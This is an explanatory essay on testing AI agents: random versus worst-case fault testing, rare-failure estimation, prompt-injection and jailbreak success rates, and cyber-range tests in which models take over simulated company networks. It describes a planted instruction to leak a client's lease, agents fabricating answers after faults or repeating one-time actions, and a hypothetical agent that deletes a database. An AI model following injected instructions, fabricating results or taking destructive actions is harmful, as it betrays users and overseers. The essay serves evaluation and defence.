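| Fault | Does fairness fit? |
|---|---|
| A timeout or brief overload while reading data | Yes |
| A locked database | Yes, if whatever holds the lock will release it |
| A limit on the number of requests | Yes, if the agent waits long enough between attempts |
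| An intermittent fault | Yes, but several quick retries may fall within the same burst |
| A missing permission or invalid request | No, until somebody corrects the cause |
| Partial or outdated data with no error | No, because the agent has no reason to retry |
| A timeout while making a payment | Only with an idempotency key or another safeguard against paying twice |

Even when the fairness assumption holds, it helps only agents that retry. In *ScrambleToolBench* (2026), Claude Sonnet 5 eventually repeated a call after a random timeout 79% of the time, and GPT-5.4 did so 59% of the time. GPT-5.4's rate fell to 44% in a harder version where the tools also changed during the task, so a failure could come from either a temporary fault or a lasting change.

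An error message often doesn't show whether the failure will go away on retry. Woo, Conde and Reviriego (2026), in *Same Error, Different Recovery*, classify errors by the right response. The agent should repeat the call after a transient error, change it after a fixable one, and stop and tell the user after an unrecoverable one. They class some errors, such as a missing file, as ambiguous because the right response depends on context.

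Many models respond badly even when the type of failure is clear. After a transient error, five of the six open models in one comparison repeated the call at most 37% of the time. Stating the right response in the prompt can help, but only if the person writing the prompt knows what it is. An evaluator who injects faults knows which are transient and which are persistent, while the operator of a live agent may have only the error message.

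## What does searching for the worst case find that random testing misses?

If each call has a 10% chance of timing out, the agent that deletes the registry's database after five timeouts in a row will do so in only about one run out of 100,000. Running it 1,000 times would leave a 99% chance of missing the deletion, but a tester who could choose the outcomes would see it in a single run by trying a long series of timeouts.

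The main argument for adversarial evaluation is that it finds failures that random testing misses. The tester looks for conditions that make the agent fail instead of sampling the conditions it normally encounters.

### How much a clean record proves

If an agent fails with probability *p* in each run, the chance that *n* independent runs contain no failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives the 95% upper bound on the failure rate after *n* runs without a failure. The bound is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3, and statisticians call this approximation the rule of three.

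For example, if an agent files 300 documents without a mistake, its failure rate could still be as high as 1%. A company that files 50,000 documents a year therefore can't rule out 500 mistakes. It would need 3,000 clean runs to lower that limit to 0.1%, and about 300,000 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing the database deletion at least once.

The rule assumes that the runs are independent and resemble the conditions of real use, including its timeouts.

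*Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a car company for which one crash would outweigh 100 million miles of driving without one. By the rule of three, the company would have to drive about 300 million miles without a crash to show with 95% confidence that its cars crash less than once per 100 million miles on average.

Clean results are more useful for common failures. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, considers an evaluator who wants to know whether a model gives harmful responses at some worrying rate or at half that rate. If the evaluator initially thinks the two equally likely, and the model then responds safely to all 520 prompts in a benchmark, Kaur's formula gives these results:

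| Worrying rate | Acceptable rate | Probability of the worrying rate after a clean test |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | 7% |
| 0.1% | 0.05% | 44% |
| 0.01% | 0.005% | 49% |

In the last row, the test barely changes the evaluator's estimate. In the middle row, one harmful response among the 520 would raise the probability of the worrying rate to only 61%. But if the evaluator can reproduce that response, it proves that the model can produce it, whereas no number of clean responses can prove that the model can't produce a harmful one.

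### Learning where an agent is likely to fail

Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind compared random testing with a guided search on two simulated tasks. In one, an agent drives a car round a track and fails if it hits a wall. In the other, an agent controls a humanoid body and fails if the body falls over.

Their adversary chose only the starting conditions of each run, either the shape of the track or the body's initial pose. The agent and chance determined everything after that. The adversary was therefore much weaker than the opponent in planning theory, who chooses the outcome of every action.

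The search needs an estimate of which starting conditions are dangerous, but a typical humanoid agent failed only once in 110,000 runs, too rarely to learn this from its failures alone. Uesato and colleagues therefore used failures from earlier in training, when the agents were worse, and from versions of the agents with random noise added to their actions. They trained a neural network on this data to estimate the probability that a given starting condition would lead to a failure. The adversary then drew 1,000 random tracks or 10,000 random poses, ran the agent on the one with the highest estimate, and repeated this with a new draw until the agent failed.

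These are the expected numbers of runs before the first failure, taking the median of five agents for each task:

| Task | Random testing | Guided search |
|---|---|---|
| Driving | 1,000 | 5 |
| Humanoid | 110,000 | 33 |

Training the humanoid agent took fewer than 300,000 runs, while random testing would need more than 300,000 to have a 95% chance of finding one failure. An evaluation with as many runs as the training could therefore have found no failures. Random testing was also poor at choosing between agents. When Uesato and colleagues compared 50 versions of the humanoid agent from different points in training, 36 never failed under random testing, so it couldn't rank those 36. Guided testing led them to a version that was more than three times as robust.

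Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that the method works only if weaker agents fail in ways similar to the final agent. If the final agent fails in a way that the weaker agents did not, the network has no data from which to predict that failure.

### Turning failures into a failure rate

The guided search found a humanoid failure in about 33 runs, but this doesn't mean that the agent fails in one run out of 33. The adversary chose unusually difficult poses. To estimate how often the agent fails under normal conditions, Uesato and colleagues used importance sampling, which tests difficult cases more often and then gives each of them less weight:

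estimated failure rate = (1/*n*) × Σ *w*ᵢ*c*ᵢ

Here *c*ᵢ is 1 if run *i* fails and 0 otherwise. The weight *w*ᵢ is the probability of that run's start in normal use divided by its probability in the test.

If 1% of the documents an agent has to file are scanned images, and it misfiles 10% of the scans and none of the rest, its true failure rate is 0.1%. There is then a 37% chance that 1,000 random runs include no failures. If the tester makes half of the test documents scans, 1,000 runs will include about 50 failures. Scans are 50 times as common in this test as in normal use, so the tester counts each failure as one fiftieth of a failure, and the estimate is still 0.1% on average. The standard error falls from 0.1 percentage points to 0.014.

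Uesato and colleagues measured how many runs importance sampling and random testing each needed to estimate the failure rate to within a factor of three, with 95% confidence. For driving, importance sampling needed 750 runs and random testing needed 11,000. For the humanoid, importance sampling needed 15,000 and random testing needed 510,000.

Estimating the humanoid's failure rate therefore took hundreds of times as many runs as finding one failure. The fastest way to find a failure is to keep testing the most dangerous start, but an accurate estimate requires testing every kind of start that can lead to failure. If the tester in the filing example forgot about handwritten documents, and the agent misfiled those too, the estimate would be too low.

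### Rare failures in language models

Researchers have applied the same ideas to language models. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) points out that if more than a billion people run agents at once, even a one-in-a-billion failure could happen many times. For a fixed prompt, its method draws responses from a distribution in which failures are more common, then reweights them to estimate how often the original model would fail.

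*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that samples only from the original model. While the model writes many responses, the method periodically shifts computation towards the unfinished ones that seem, based on the model's internal activity, most likely to end in the rare failure.

Other methods choose where to test more. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) starts with a shallow test of every prompt, then spends the remaining budget on those most likely to hide a failure. *ProbeLLM* (2026) alternates between exploring new topics and writing variations on questions the model has already got wrong. Because such a test deliberately looks where failures are likely, the share of failures it finds doesn't measure how often the model fails overall. *Estimating Rare Events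 in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) also distinguishes finding one failure from estimating its probability.

These methods search over prompts or over the model's own responses. To find the agent that deletes a database after five timeouts, a tester would also have to vary what the registry sends back.

### When somebody really is attacking

The adversary in those tests is a tool for finding mistakes, but an agent that reads emails or web pages may face real adversaries. In an indirect prompt injection, a third party hides instructions in content that the agent will read. For instance, someone might upload a document to the registry containing an instruction to send them another client's lease.

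Random testing is a poor guide to the risk of attacks, even with a very large sample. Few ordinary web pages contain an attack today, but attackers will use a method more often once they learn it works.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a public competition to find indirect prompt injections and turns the entries into a benchmark of 2,679 attacks. These cover 41 harmful behaviours in settings where agents used tools, wrote code or operated a computer. The benchmark includes up to nine successful attacks for each combination of model and behaviour. An agent's score therefore measures its resistance to attacks that have already worked, and does not show how dangerous a typical web page is.

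Attackers can try more than once, so some developers and testers report attack success rates by number of attempts. The table combines figures from VentureBeat and two Decoder articles, *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* and *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. Gray Swan is a security firm.

| Model and test | Attempts | Attacker succeeds |
|---|---|---|
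| Claude Opus 4.5, Gray Swan | 1 | 4.7% |
| | 10 | 33.6% |
| | 100 | 63% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, graphical interface, no safeguards | 1 | 17.8% |
| | 200 | 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, graphical interface, with safeguards | 200 | 57.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, Gray Swan | 15 | 5.5% |
| Claude Opus 5, Gray Swan | 15 | 2.0% |

If every attempt against Opus 4.5 had an independent 4.7% chance of success, ten attempts would succeed 38% of the time and 100 attempts 99% of the time. The measured rate is close to this prediction for ten attempts but far below it for 100. Attacks on some targets probably fail however often the attacker tries, just as an agent may fail some tasks however many attempts it gets. An attacker who learns from each failure would instead raise the rate. So the success rate for one attempt is not enough to predict the rate for 100.

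A success rate per attack can hide even more, because it doesn't show how the successes are spread across websites. When Anthropic tested Opus 4.5 in a browser with improved safeguards, 1.4% of attacks succeeded. If every website were equally vulnerable, an attacker who made 100 independent attempts per site would succeed at least once on 76% of them. But if all the successes came from a few sites where every attack worked, only 1.4% of sites would be affected.

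Newer models resist attacks better. According to The Decoder, no attack succeeded against Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios, though by the rule of three, the same attackers could still succeed in up to about 2.3% of similar scenarios. Anthropic's September *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 describes that model as the company's most robust yet on an external benchmark of indirect prompt injections.

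An attack's measured success rate also depends on how testers count successes. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, studied attempts to get a model to answer requests it should refuse. One method succeeded in 96.0% of cases when they counted every response without a refusal phrase, but in 2.7% when another model judged whether the response was a usable answer. For one of the tested models, many of the "successes" only translated the request back into English.

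Changing the number of attempts could also reverse a ranking. One attack method beat another by 32 percentage points when it could generate up to 25 responses and the other only one. When each could generate at most five, the first method lost by 50 points, although the researchers had also reduced the number of separate searches it ran. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies, recommends that testers fix the number of attempts in advance.

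### Tests that no agent could pass

An adversary without limits can make every task impossible, and careful and reckless agents then get the same score.

In Kaur's analysis, if a search finds harmful behaviour in 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones, one search that finds nothing cuts the odds that a model is unsafe by a factor of nine. A passive benchmark would need about 4,400 prompts with no harmful behaviour to cut the odds as much, if a harm rate of 0.1% is worrying and 0.05% is acceptable. If the search instead finds harm in 90% of safe and unsafe models alike, its result is no evidence of whether a model is safe. A high attack success rate therefore doesn't show that a test is good. Testers could estimate how often their search finds harm in unsafe and safe models by running it on agents with known flaws and on corrected versions of the same agents.

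One remedy is to limit the adversary. Uesato and colleagues allowed only tracks and poses that could come up in normal use. They took the humanoid's poses from another agent's successful runs, skipping the first ten seconds, so they knew it was possible to stay upright. Similarly, evaluators testing planted instructions can let the attacker edit a web page but not the user's request, and those testing timeouts can cap the number of faults.

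Another remedy is to check that the task still had a solution. *Uncovering Systemic and Environment Errors in Autonomous Systems Using Differential Testing* (Mehta, Anand and colleagues, 2025) introduces AIProbe, a tool that automates this check. It generates many versions of a task and runs the agent on them. A separate search program then tries actions in the simulator to find a sequence that completes each version. When the agent fails, the fault is the agent's if the program finds such a sequence, and the environment's if the program shows that none exists.

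In one test, an agent had to cross a grid without stepping in lava. On average, 6,815 of the 10,000 generated grids had no safe route. The standard agent failed on all of those and on none of the other 3,185. A tester looking only at the raw score would have reported a 32% success rate for an agent that made no mistakes. Versions with deliberate flaws failed on 2,138 of the solvable grids, so the test did expose real faults.

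Asking for difficult tests can produce more impossible ones. Mehta and colleagues had GPT-4o write 10,000 lava tasks that the agent was likely to fail, and the standard agent failed 8,793 of them. It had failed none of the solvable grids in the main test, so most of these tasks were probably impossible.

The search program sometimes runs out of time without giving an answer, as it did on about 7,700 of 10,000 configurations of the game Flappy Bird. It also works only in fully deterministic environments, which ruled out a simulated walking robot that failed about 7,900 of its 10,000 tests.

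To extend the check to nondeterministic environments, evaluators must decide what counts as a solution. If the registry offers no drafts, submitting the document once can work, so a program that looks for one successful sequence will classify the task as solvable. An agent that fails against an opponent who blocks every submission will then be marked as having made a mistake, although no agent could have succeeded. For a test against an opponent, the program should instead look for a strong plan, which succeeds whatever the opponent does within its limits. For example, if the registry can time out at most twice, submitting up to three times is a strong plan, and an agent with enough time that fails to file the document has made a mistake.

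### Worst cases that the tester didn't think of

When testers run an agent under a handful of altered conditions, such as a slow server or a reworded request, the lowest score is only the worst among those conditions, though testers sometimes report it as the agent's worst case. If one condition in a thousand makes the agent fail, a random sample of ten has about a 1% chance of including it.

Retesting an agent on its past failures can also miss the failures that remain. Uesato and colleagues reran agents from the starts that had caused failures during training. One of the five humanoid agents no longer failed from any of those starts but still failed from others. Developers can likewise train a model to resist published attacks without making it resistant to new ones. The organisers of the prompt-injection competition therefore withheld most of their attacks from the public, and VentureBeat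 reports that Anthropic tested Opus 4.8 in 129 web environments that it had kept out of the model's training.

The strength of the attacker matters as much as the choice of conditions. In a coding environment, all 200 injection attempts against Opus 4.6 failed. Against the newer Opus 4.8, also in a coding environment, 7.03% of single attempts succeeded without safeguards and 2.09% with them. The newer model may be more vulnerable, but the attacks or the environments may also have become harder to resist. The 200 earlier failures didn't prove that coding agents were safe from injection.

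### Failures without a frequency

A worst case such as the database deletion shows that a flaw exists and what triggers it, but how much harm the flaw does if left unfixed depends on how often five timeouts in a row happen in practice.

For faults of this kind, testers can search for failures first and then separately estimate how often they occur, using importance sampling or logs of normal use. Both estimation methods need a stable set of normal conditions to measure against. Attacks don't have one, because attackers choose their targets and change their methods when a defence improves.

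OpenAI trained an automated attacker, GPT-Red, through self-play and used it to test its GPT-5.6 models. About 0.05% of its direct attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded, while the average success rate for instructions hidden in emails, web pages and other content was 3.77%. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* notes that these percentages describe attempts in OpenAI's test environments, not the probability of a breach in real use. To get that probability, an evaluator would also need to know how many people will attack the agent, how skilled they are and how often they will try.

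## Which assumption suits tests of reliability?

A company can measure how often its own tools time out, though nobody knows how often attackers will target an agent. To test an agent's reliability, evaluators can therefore try to reproduce ordinary conditions and count successes. Several current tests do this by drawing faults at random and reporting an average. Their designers are assuming a stochastic environment, although they don't always say so.

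For example, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2026), in *From Task Solving to Robust Real-World Adaptation in LLM Agents*, had five models play a game in which the player explores a grid, collects three keys and leaves through a door. Moves sometimes fail, and noise makes the player see some tiles wrongly. For each game, the researchers drew the noise level at random between 0 and 20% and the chance of a failed move between 0 and 10%. The best model won 38% of its 50 games on the largest grid, but different ranges would have given a different figure.

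Winning also takes luck, so even a perfect player may lose some games. The standard map contains only two keys, and the player has to get the third from a hidden cell or from a special tile that produces a key at most half the time.

### Measuring consistency and fault robustness

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The models attempted 165 general-assistant tasks from a benchmark called GAIA and 26 airline customer-service tasks from τ-bench, with five runs per task. Two of the study's twelve measures are especially relevant here:

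- Outcome consistency is the average of (2*p* − 1)² over all tasks, where *p* is the share of a task's runs that succeeded.
- Fault robustness is the agent's accuracy with injected faults divided by its accuracy without them, with a maximum of 1.

A task scores 1 for consistency whether the agent always completes it or always fails it. Over five runs, one or four successes score 0.36, and two or three score 0.04.

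Neither outcome consistency nor fault robustness measures how often an agent succeeds. Claude 3 Haiku completed 20.5% of the airline tasks and GPT-5.2 completed 60.3%, according to Princeton's *Claude 3 Haiku* and *GPT-5.2* pages. But their outcome consistency was nearly the same, at 0.76 and 0.80, and both had a perfect score for fault robustness.

Over the 24 months the models span, accuracy rose steadily but overall reliability improved only a little, with moderate gains on τ-bench and barely visible ones on GAIA. In Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, which gives the study's corrected scores, outcome consistency ranges from 0.55 to 0.87. Fault robustness is much higher, with 12 of the 15 agents at 0.95 or above. Rewording the instructions hurt most agents more than the faults did. Rabanser and colleagues conclude that models handle technical failures gracefully but remain sensitive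 to superficial changes in wording.

### Do the injected faults last?

The high fault scores depend partly on how the test creates faults. A program selects 20% of tool calls for a fault, and 90% of those faults are timeouts, server errors, rate limits or network errors, all of which an agent can easily notice. According to the pseudocode in the study's appendix, the program then retries the call itself up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and 70% chance of success. The agent sees a fault only if all three retries fail:

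0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.021

So only about 2% of calls would return a fault to the agent. Faults also don't persist, because the program makes a fresh draw for every call. If the agent repeated a failed call, it would get a normal response about 98% of the time.

Under this procedure, a run with ten tool calls has an 81% chance of containing no fault that the agent can see. An agent that gave up at the first error would still score about 0.81 for fault robustness, which is also the lowest score on the tracker. According to the text beside the pseudocode, however, the agent does the retrying. If every injected fault reached the agent, one that gave up at the first error would score only 0.11, and scores near 1 would be good evidence that an agent can recover from faults.

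Iannillo and colleagues found a much larger effect when nearly all faults were permanent, with agents keeping only 40% of their fault-free score. This contrast suggests that persistence matters but doesn't establish it, because the two studies also differed in models, tasks, kinds of fault and scoring methods. The ToolMaze results are better evidence, because the same agents recovered from visible transient faults about twice as often as from visible permanent ones.

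### Changing the request, the faults and the desktop

A test can vary several conditions together. *ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2025) combines repeated runs, three levels of rewording and two rates of tool faults in a grid. The study covered 20 tasks, two older models (Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o) and two agent designs, with two runs for each combination. It totalled 1,280 runs, including a separate comparison of fault types.

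Rewording the request and adding distractions lowered Gemini's success rate from 96.9% to 88.1% (from 155 to 141 of 160 runs). In the comparison of fault types, agents succeeded in 98.75% of runs with only timeouts and 93.75% of runs with only rate limits. Gupta concludes that rate limits do the most harm, but the difference is four runs out of 80. Even if all the runs were independent, chance would produce a gap at least that large about one time in five.

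The benchmark says a retry can't fix some faults, such as a change in the format of a tool's data. But its published algorithm draws a new fault, or none, for every call, so even a format change can disappear on the next attempt. A real format change would normally affect every call until somebody adapted the agent or the tool.

In *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026) ran three models three times on each of 361 computer tasks. For the varied condition, they kept one of the ordinary runs and added one run on each of two altered desktops, changing features such as the wallpaper, cursor size, dock position, icon style and time zone.

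| Model | One run succeeds, same desktop | One run succeeds, varied desktops | All three succeed, same desktop | All three succeed, varied desktops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.2% | 67.5% | 61.2% | 55.7% |
| GPT-5 | 57.6% | 56.1% | 45.4% | 41.6% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 50.8% | 51.6% | 35.7% | 35.5% |

Only Claude's decline was statistically significant, and two altered desktops are a small sample of the desktops people use. Still, the result suggests that a high pass^k measured on one desktop may not hold for someone with a different setup.

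### Why averages suit ordinary work

Suppose a company uses an agent to process 10,000 insurance claims a year, and the agent mishandles 2% of them at random. The company can expect about 200 mistakes, and the actual number will usually be between 170 and 230. It can work out what those mistakes cost and compare them with the mistakes its human staff make. The company couldn't do this with a worst-case score.

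Worst-case scoring can also reject an agent that is good enough. Suppose the document registry from the earlier example offers no drafts, and the agent submits up to five times before asking a person for help. If each submission has a 10% chance of timing out, the agent needs help with one document in 100,000. It would score zero against an opponent who blocked every submission.

Rejecting an agent can also do harm. If the insurer's staff mishandle 3% of claims, rejecting an agent that mishandles 2% leads to about 100 more mistakes a year. This comparison assumes that the staff's mistakes and the agent's are equally serious.

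Engineers accept some probability of failure even when lives are at stake. Rabanser and colleagues note that the US Federal Aviation Administration has a target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. Testing alone could hardly demonstrate such a low rate, so engineers also analyse how a system could fail. For instance, the US nuclear regulator models thousands of possible failures in reactors.

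The acceptable failure rate also depends on whether anyone checks the agent's work. A programmer who reviews an agent's code before using it can catch many of its mistakes. Princeton researchers consider a 90% success rate unacceptable for an agent that works unattended if its failures are unpredictable.

### What an average can hide

An agent's average success rate across a group of users may not describe any one of them. Suppose 1,000 customers each file 20 documents through an agent that succeeds 95% of the time. If failures are random, about 640 customers see at least one failure, but only about three see five or more. If the agent instead fails whenever a customer's name contains an accent, and 5% of customers have such a name, 50 people can never file anything and the other 950 have no failures.

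The average is 95% in both cases, but in the second, retrying doesn't help and the same people suffer every failure. A similar concern applies to the desktop experiment, because most people keep their dock in the same place from day to day. Evaluators can look for such patterns by reporting results separately for each user group or condition, but only if the test includes enough variety.

A success rate also doesn't distinguish between kinds of failure. When Kaynar and colleagues stopped agents from reasoning in writing before they acted, the share of correct answers after a fault stayed at about 46%. But the share of fabricated answers rose from 17% to 26%, replacing honest reports that the data was unavailable.

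In another of their experiments, a second model monitored the agent and could ask it to reconsider its answer. For Claude Haiku 4.5, this lowered the share of correct answers by 5.7 percentage points and the share of fabricated ones by 6.9. An evaluator who counted only correct answers would think the monitor had made the agent worse.

Another problem with tests in which every fault can clear is that they reward agents for only retrying. Suppose a task needs one successful call, and the first attempt fails 20% of the time. One agent makes up to five attempts. Another retries once and, if that fails, switches to a backup service that works 95% of the time. The table compares two cases, a test where every retry has an 80% chance of success and a service where half of the initial faults never clear.

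| Agent | Every fault can clear | Half of the faults persist |
|---|---|---|
| Makes up to five attempts | 99.97% | 90.0% |
| Retries once, then switches | 99.8% | 99.4% |

The first agent does slightly better on the test, but the second does much better on the real service. The evaluator was right to use probabilities, since both environments are stochastic, but wrong to assume that calls fail independently of each other. A better test would sample how long each fault lasts as well as whether it occurs, ideally from records of the services that the agent will use.

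### When a worst-case test errs on the safe side

An agent that completes a task whatever an opponent does will also complete it in a random or fair environment with the same possible outcomes. An evaluator who wants to avoid deploying an unreliable agent can therefore assume the environment is adversarial, because they may then reject a good agent but won't approve a bad one.

This guarantee holds only if the evaluator has listed every possible outcome and the agent succeeds against all of the opponent's choices. A search that finds no failures doesn't prove the second condition. The guarantee also doesn't cover instructions that an attacker plants in a web page, unless the evaluator has included them among the possible outcomes.

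The adversarial assumption makes most sense when a safe policy exists and adds little overhead. In the original filing example, using "draft, then send" instead of repeated submission would add about 44,000 calls a year for 50,000 documents. Those extra calls may be worth making to protect against an outage of unknown length, but may not be if timeouts always clear within seconds.

Silent faults make it harder to judge whether a precaution is worth taking. *SSCBench* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) studied faults such as an airline tool that reports a successful flight change but leaves the reservation as it was. An agent could catch this by rereading every reservation after changing it, but that requires an extra call each time. Whether the extra calls are worthwhile depends on how often tools wrongly report success, which a worst-case test doesn't measure.

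He et al. included a fault only if the agent could have found evidence against the false information before using it. Without this rule, a tester could fail an agent for missing something it had no way to discover. In 44 of the 1,191 runs with faults, the agent relied on the false information and contrary evidence appeared at some point. In 27 of those 44, the evidence appeared only after the agent had first used the affected information. Those agents failed to check in time, which is a different weakness from ignoring evidence they already had.

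### Errors that nobody can undo

An agent that fails to file a document today can often file it tomorrow, but it can't recover a document after deleting the only copy. Averaging the two kinds of error together would let an agent offset the effect of destroyed files on its score by completing more routine work.

Rabanser and colleagues therefore leave safety out of their overall reliability score. They calculate a separate safety score as 1 minus the product of the probability of a violation and its average severity, where severity is 0.25, 0.5 or 1. Because this score is still an average, an agent that causes the most severe kind of harm in 1% of tasks scores 0.99, the same as one that commits only minor violations in 4% of tasks. The study also reports how often violations occur and how severe they are, and readers need both figures to tell these agents apart.

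Retrying can make irreversible errors more likely. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, causes permanent damage with probability *r*, and otherwise changes nothing. If the agent keeps trying until one of the first two happens, the probability that it ends with damage is:

*r* / (*p* + *r*)

When an agent retries until it succeeds and each attempt has a 0.1% risk of causing damage, the total risk is 0.11% on a service where attempts succeed 90% of the time and 0.99% on one where they succeed 10% of the time. The agent is nearly nine times as likely to cause damage on the less reliable service because it makes more attempts. Both services are fair, so an evaluator who assumed fairness and counted only eventual successes would miss the difference.

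A check of the final result can miss the damage too, so a test needs to record what the agent does along the way. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* tested an agent that was told to retry failed calls without checking whether the first attempt had worked. On a simulated invoicing task with frequent faults, the agent reached the correct final state in 24 of 25 runs, but in 19 of them it repeated an action that should have happened only once. When the software checked for success before each retry, all 25 runs reached the correct state and only five included a repeated action. The experiment used one model and two tasks, so the rates may not apply elsewhere.

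For errors like these, evaluators have good reason to search for the worst case even when the rest of the test uses averages. Once a search finds such an error, developers can try to make it impossible, for example by requiring a person to confirm every deletion. If they can't, the evaluator can set a strict limit on how often the error may happen in normal use, and the agent has to meet that limit no matter how many other tasks it completes.

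## Which assumption suits tests of dangerous capabilities?

Assuming an adversarial environment is a cautious choice when testing reliability, because an agent that succeeds against an opponent will also succeed in ordinary conditions. But when the agent's success is the harm, the same assumption can lead evaluators to underestimate the risk. Suppose they want to know whether an agent could file a forged deed. If their simulated registry blocks every submission, the agent fails, and they may conclude that it poses no threat. But at a real registry that times out 10% of the time, the agent's first submission would have a 90% chance of going through.

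### Why caution reverses

For a harmful task, the cautious assumption is that random outcomes all favour the agent. If the agent fails even then, it will also fail when the randomness is fair or adversarial.

| Test environment | If the agent succeeds | If the agent fails |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile | It would succeed in real conditions too | It might still succeed in real conditions |
| Favourable | It might fail in real conditions | It would fail in real conditions too |

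This reasoning holds only if the test includes every outcome that could really happen and the agent behaves the same way in the test as outside it.

A favourable test overstates the danger, because an agent that can only force the submission and hope for luck would pass it. Developers who relied on such tests would restrict some models that pose little threat. Those restrictions can hinder security teams, who use the same skills to find and fix flaws. OpenAI, for example, offers only approved security users the version of GPT-6.2 Astra that refuses fewer hacking requests, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

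Capability tests also concern more than the agent's usual behaviour. A company deploying an agent cares about the policy the agent will actually follow, but someone worried about misuse cares about any policy an attacker could get it to follow with better prompts, more time or extra tools. Evaluators call drawing out a model's best performance "elicitation". Poor elicitation, like a hostile environment, makes the agent fail and the model look safer than it is.

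### Which plan does each claim require?

"The model can hack a company" could mean several things, and each requires different evidence.

| Claim about a harmful task | What the agent must have | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| It can't do it | Not even a weak plan | Failure in a favourable environment despite thorough elicitation |
| It can do it with luck | A weak plan | One genuine success |
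| It can do it if nobody stops it retrying | A strong cyclic plan | Repeated success despite setbacks, with no opponent |
| It can do it dependably against opposition | Something close to a strong plan | Repeated success against defenders who respond |

The last claim can't require a strong plan in the literal sense, because a defender who disconnects the whole network defeats every attack. Evaluators have to choose limits for the defender, such as the staff and tools of a typical company.

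Taken literally, "it can't do it" is also too strong. A language model usually gives every possible token a nonzero probability, so unless the decoder cuts off the unlikely ones, the model could in principle produce a working attack by chance. A useful claim of inability therefore needs numbers, such as "it has less than a 1% chance of succeeding within 100 attempts of a given length".

Developers' definitions of dangerous capabilities often omit success rates and numbers of attempts. OpenAI places a model at "Critical", the top cybersecurity level in its safety framework, if the model can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target given only a high-level goal. A model also qualifies if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems without human help. The definition includes neither number, and it doesn't specify whether anyone is defending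 the target. A model that succeeds once in 100 runs and one that succeeds every time could both meet it.

In its early assessment of Astra, OpenAI could not rule out the Critical level. This is the cautious way to phrase a finding about a dangerous capability, because it leaves the burden of proof on anyone who claims the model lacks that capability.

Outside evaluators also mix the claims. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, reports that the model solved 20 of 22 short challenges at least once. The model's average success rate on a suite of longer scenarios was 59%, up from 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The first result shows that the model has weak plans for nearly all the short challenges, but not how often those plans work.

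### Results from simulated company networks

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks that a model tries to break into and take over without human help. One range, The Last Ones, simulates a corporate network with about 20 machines. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours.

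Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos's offensive capabilities and limits* reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the whole attack. AISI then tested a newer version of Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and published the results in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, published in December 2026, covers a harder range with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in.

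| Range | Model | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, first version tested | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

Three successes are enough to prove that a weak plan exists, but ten runs give only a rough estimate of how often it works. The 95% confidence interval for three successes in ten runs is 7% to 65%. The improvement from three to six could be luck, because two equally good versions with a success rate near 45% would differ by three or more successes about a quarter of the time. Stronger evidence that the newer version is better comes from a second range, Cooling Tower, which it solved in three of ten attempts and which no model had solved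 before.

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs on Zero Energy. If the runs are independent, we can be 95% confident that its success rate under those conditions is at least 78%. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that the model's median successful run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra. The fastest run took the five hours given in the headline.

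### How the test conditions affect the Zero Energy result

Several conditions made the range easier or harder than a real attack would be. Thesis9 lists most of them.

| Condition in the test | Compared with a real attack |
|---|---|
| No security team watched or responded | Easier |
| AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards | Easier than with the public version |
| A configuration error gave the models extra access to internal systems | Easier than starting from outside |
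| The models had no internet access | Probably harder |
| The network was small, with no cloud systems or real users | Could be either, with less to navigate but fewer ways in |

Zero Energy had automated security controls, but no person responded to the intrusion by changing the defences. A model whose approach failed could try another. In planning terms, this is closer to a fair environment than an adversarial one. The result is good evidence that the Astra models can take over such a network if nobody intervenes, but weak evidence about what would happen if defenders responded. AISI nevertheless regards the range as a marked step up from The Last Ones, a small and weakly defended network.

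The configuration error matters most for claims about breaking in. The models had no login details, but they started as if an attacker had already gained a foothold. The 12 successes therefore don't show how often the model could get from the internet to that foothold. In the next version, AISI plans to test starts from outside and inside the network separately.

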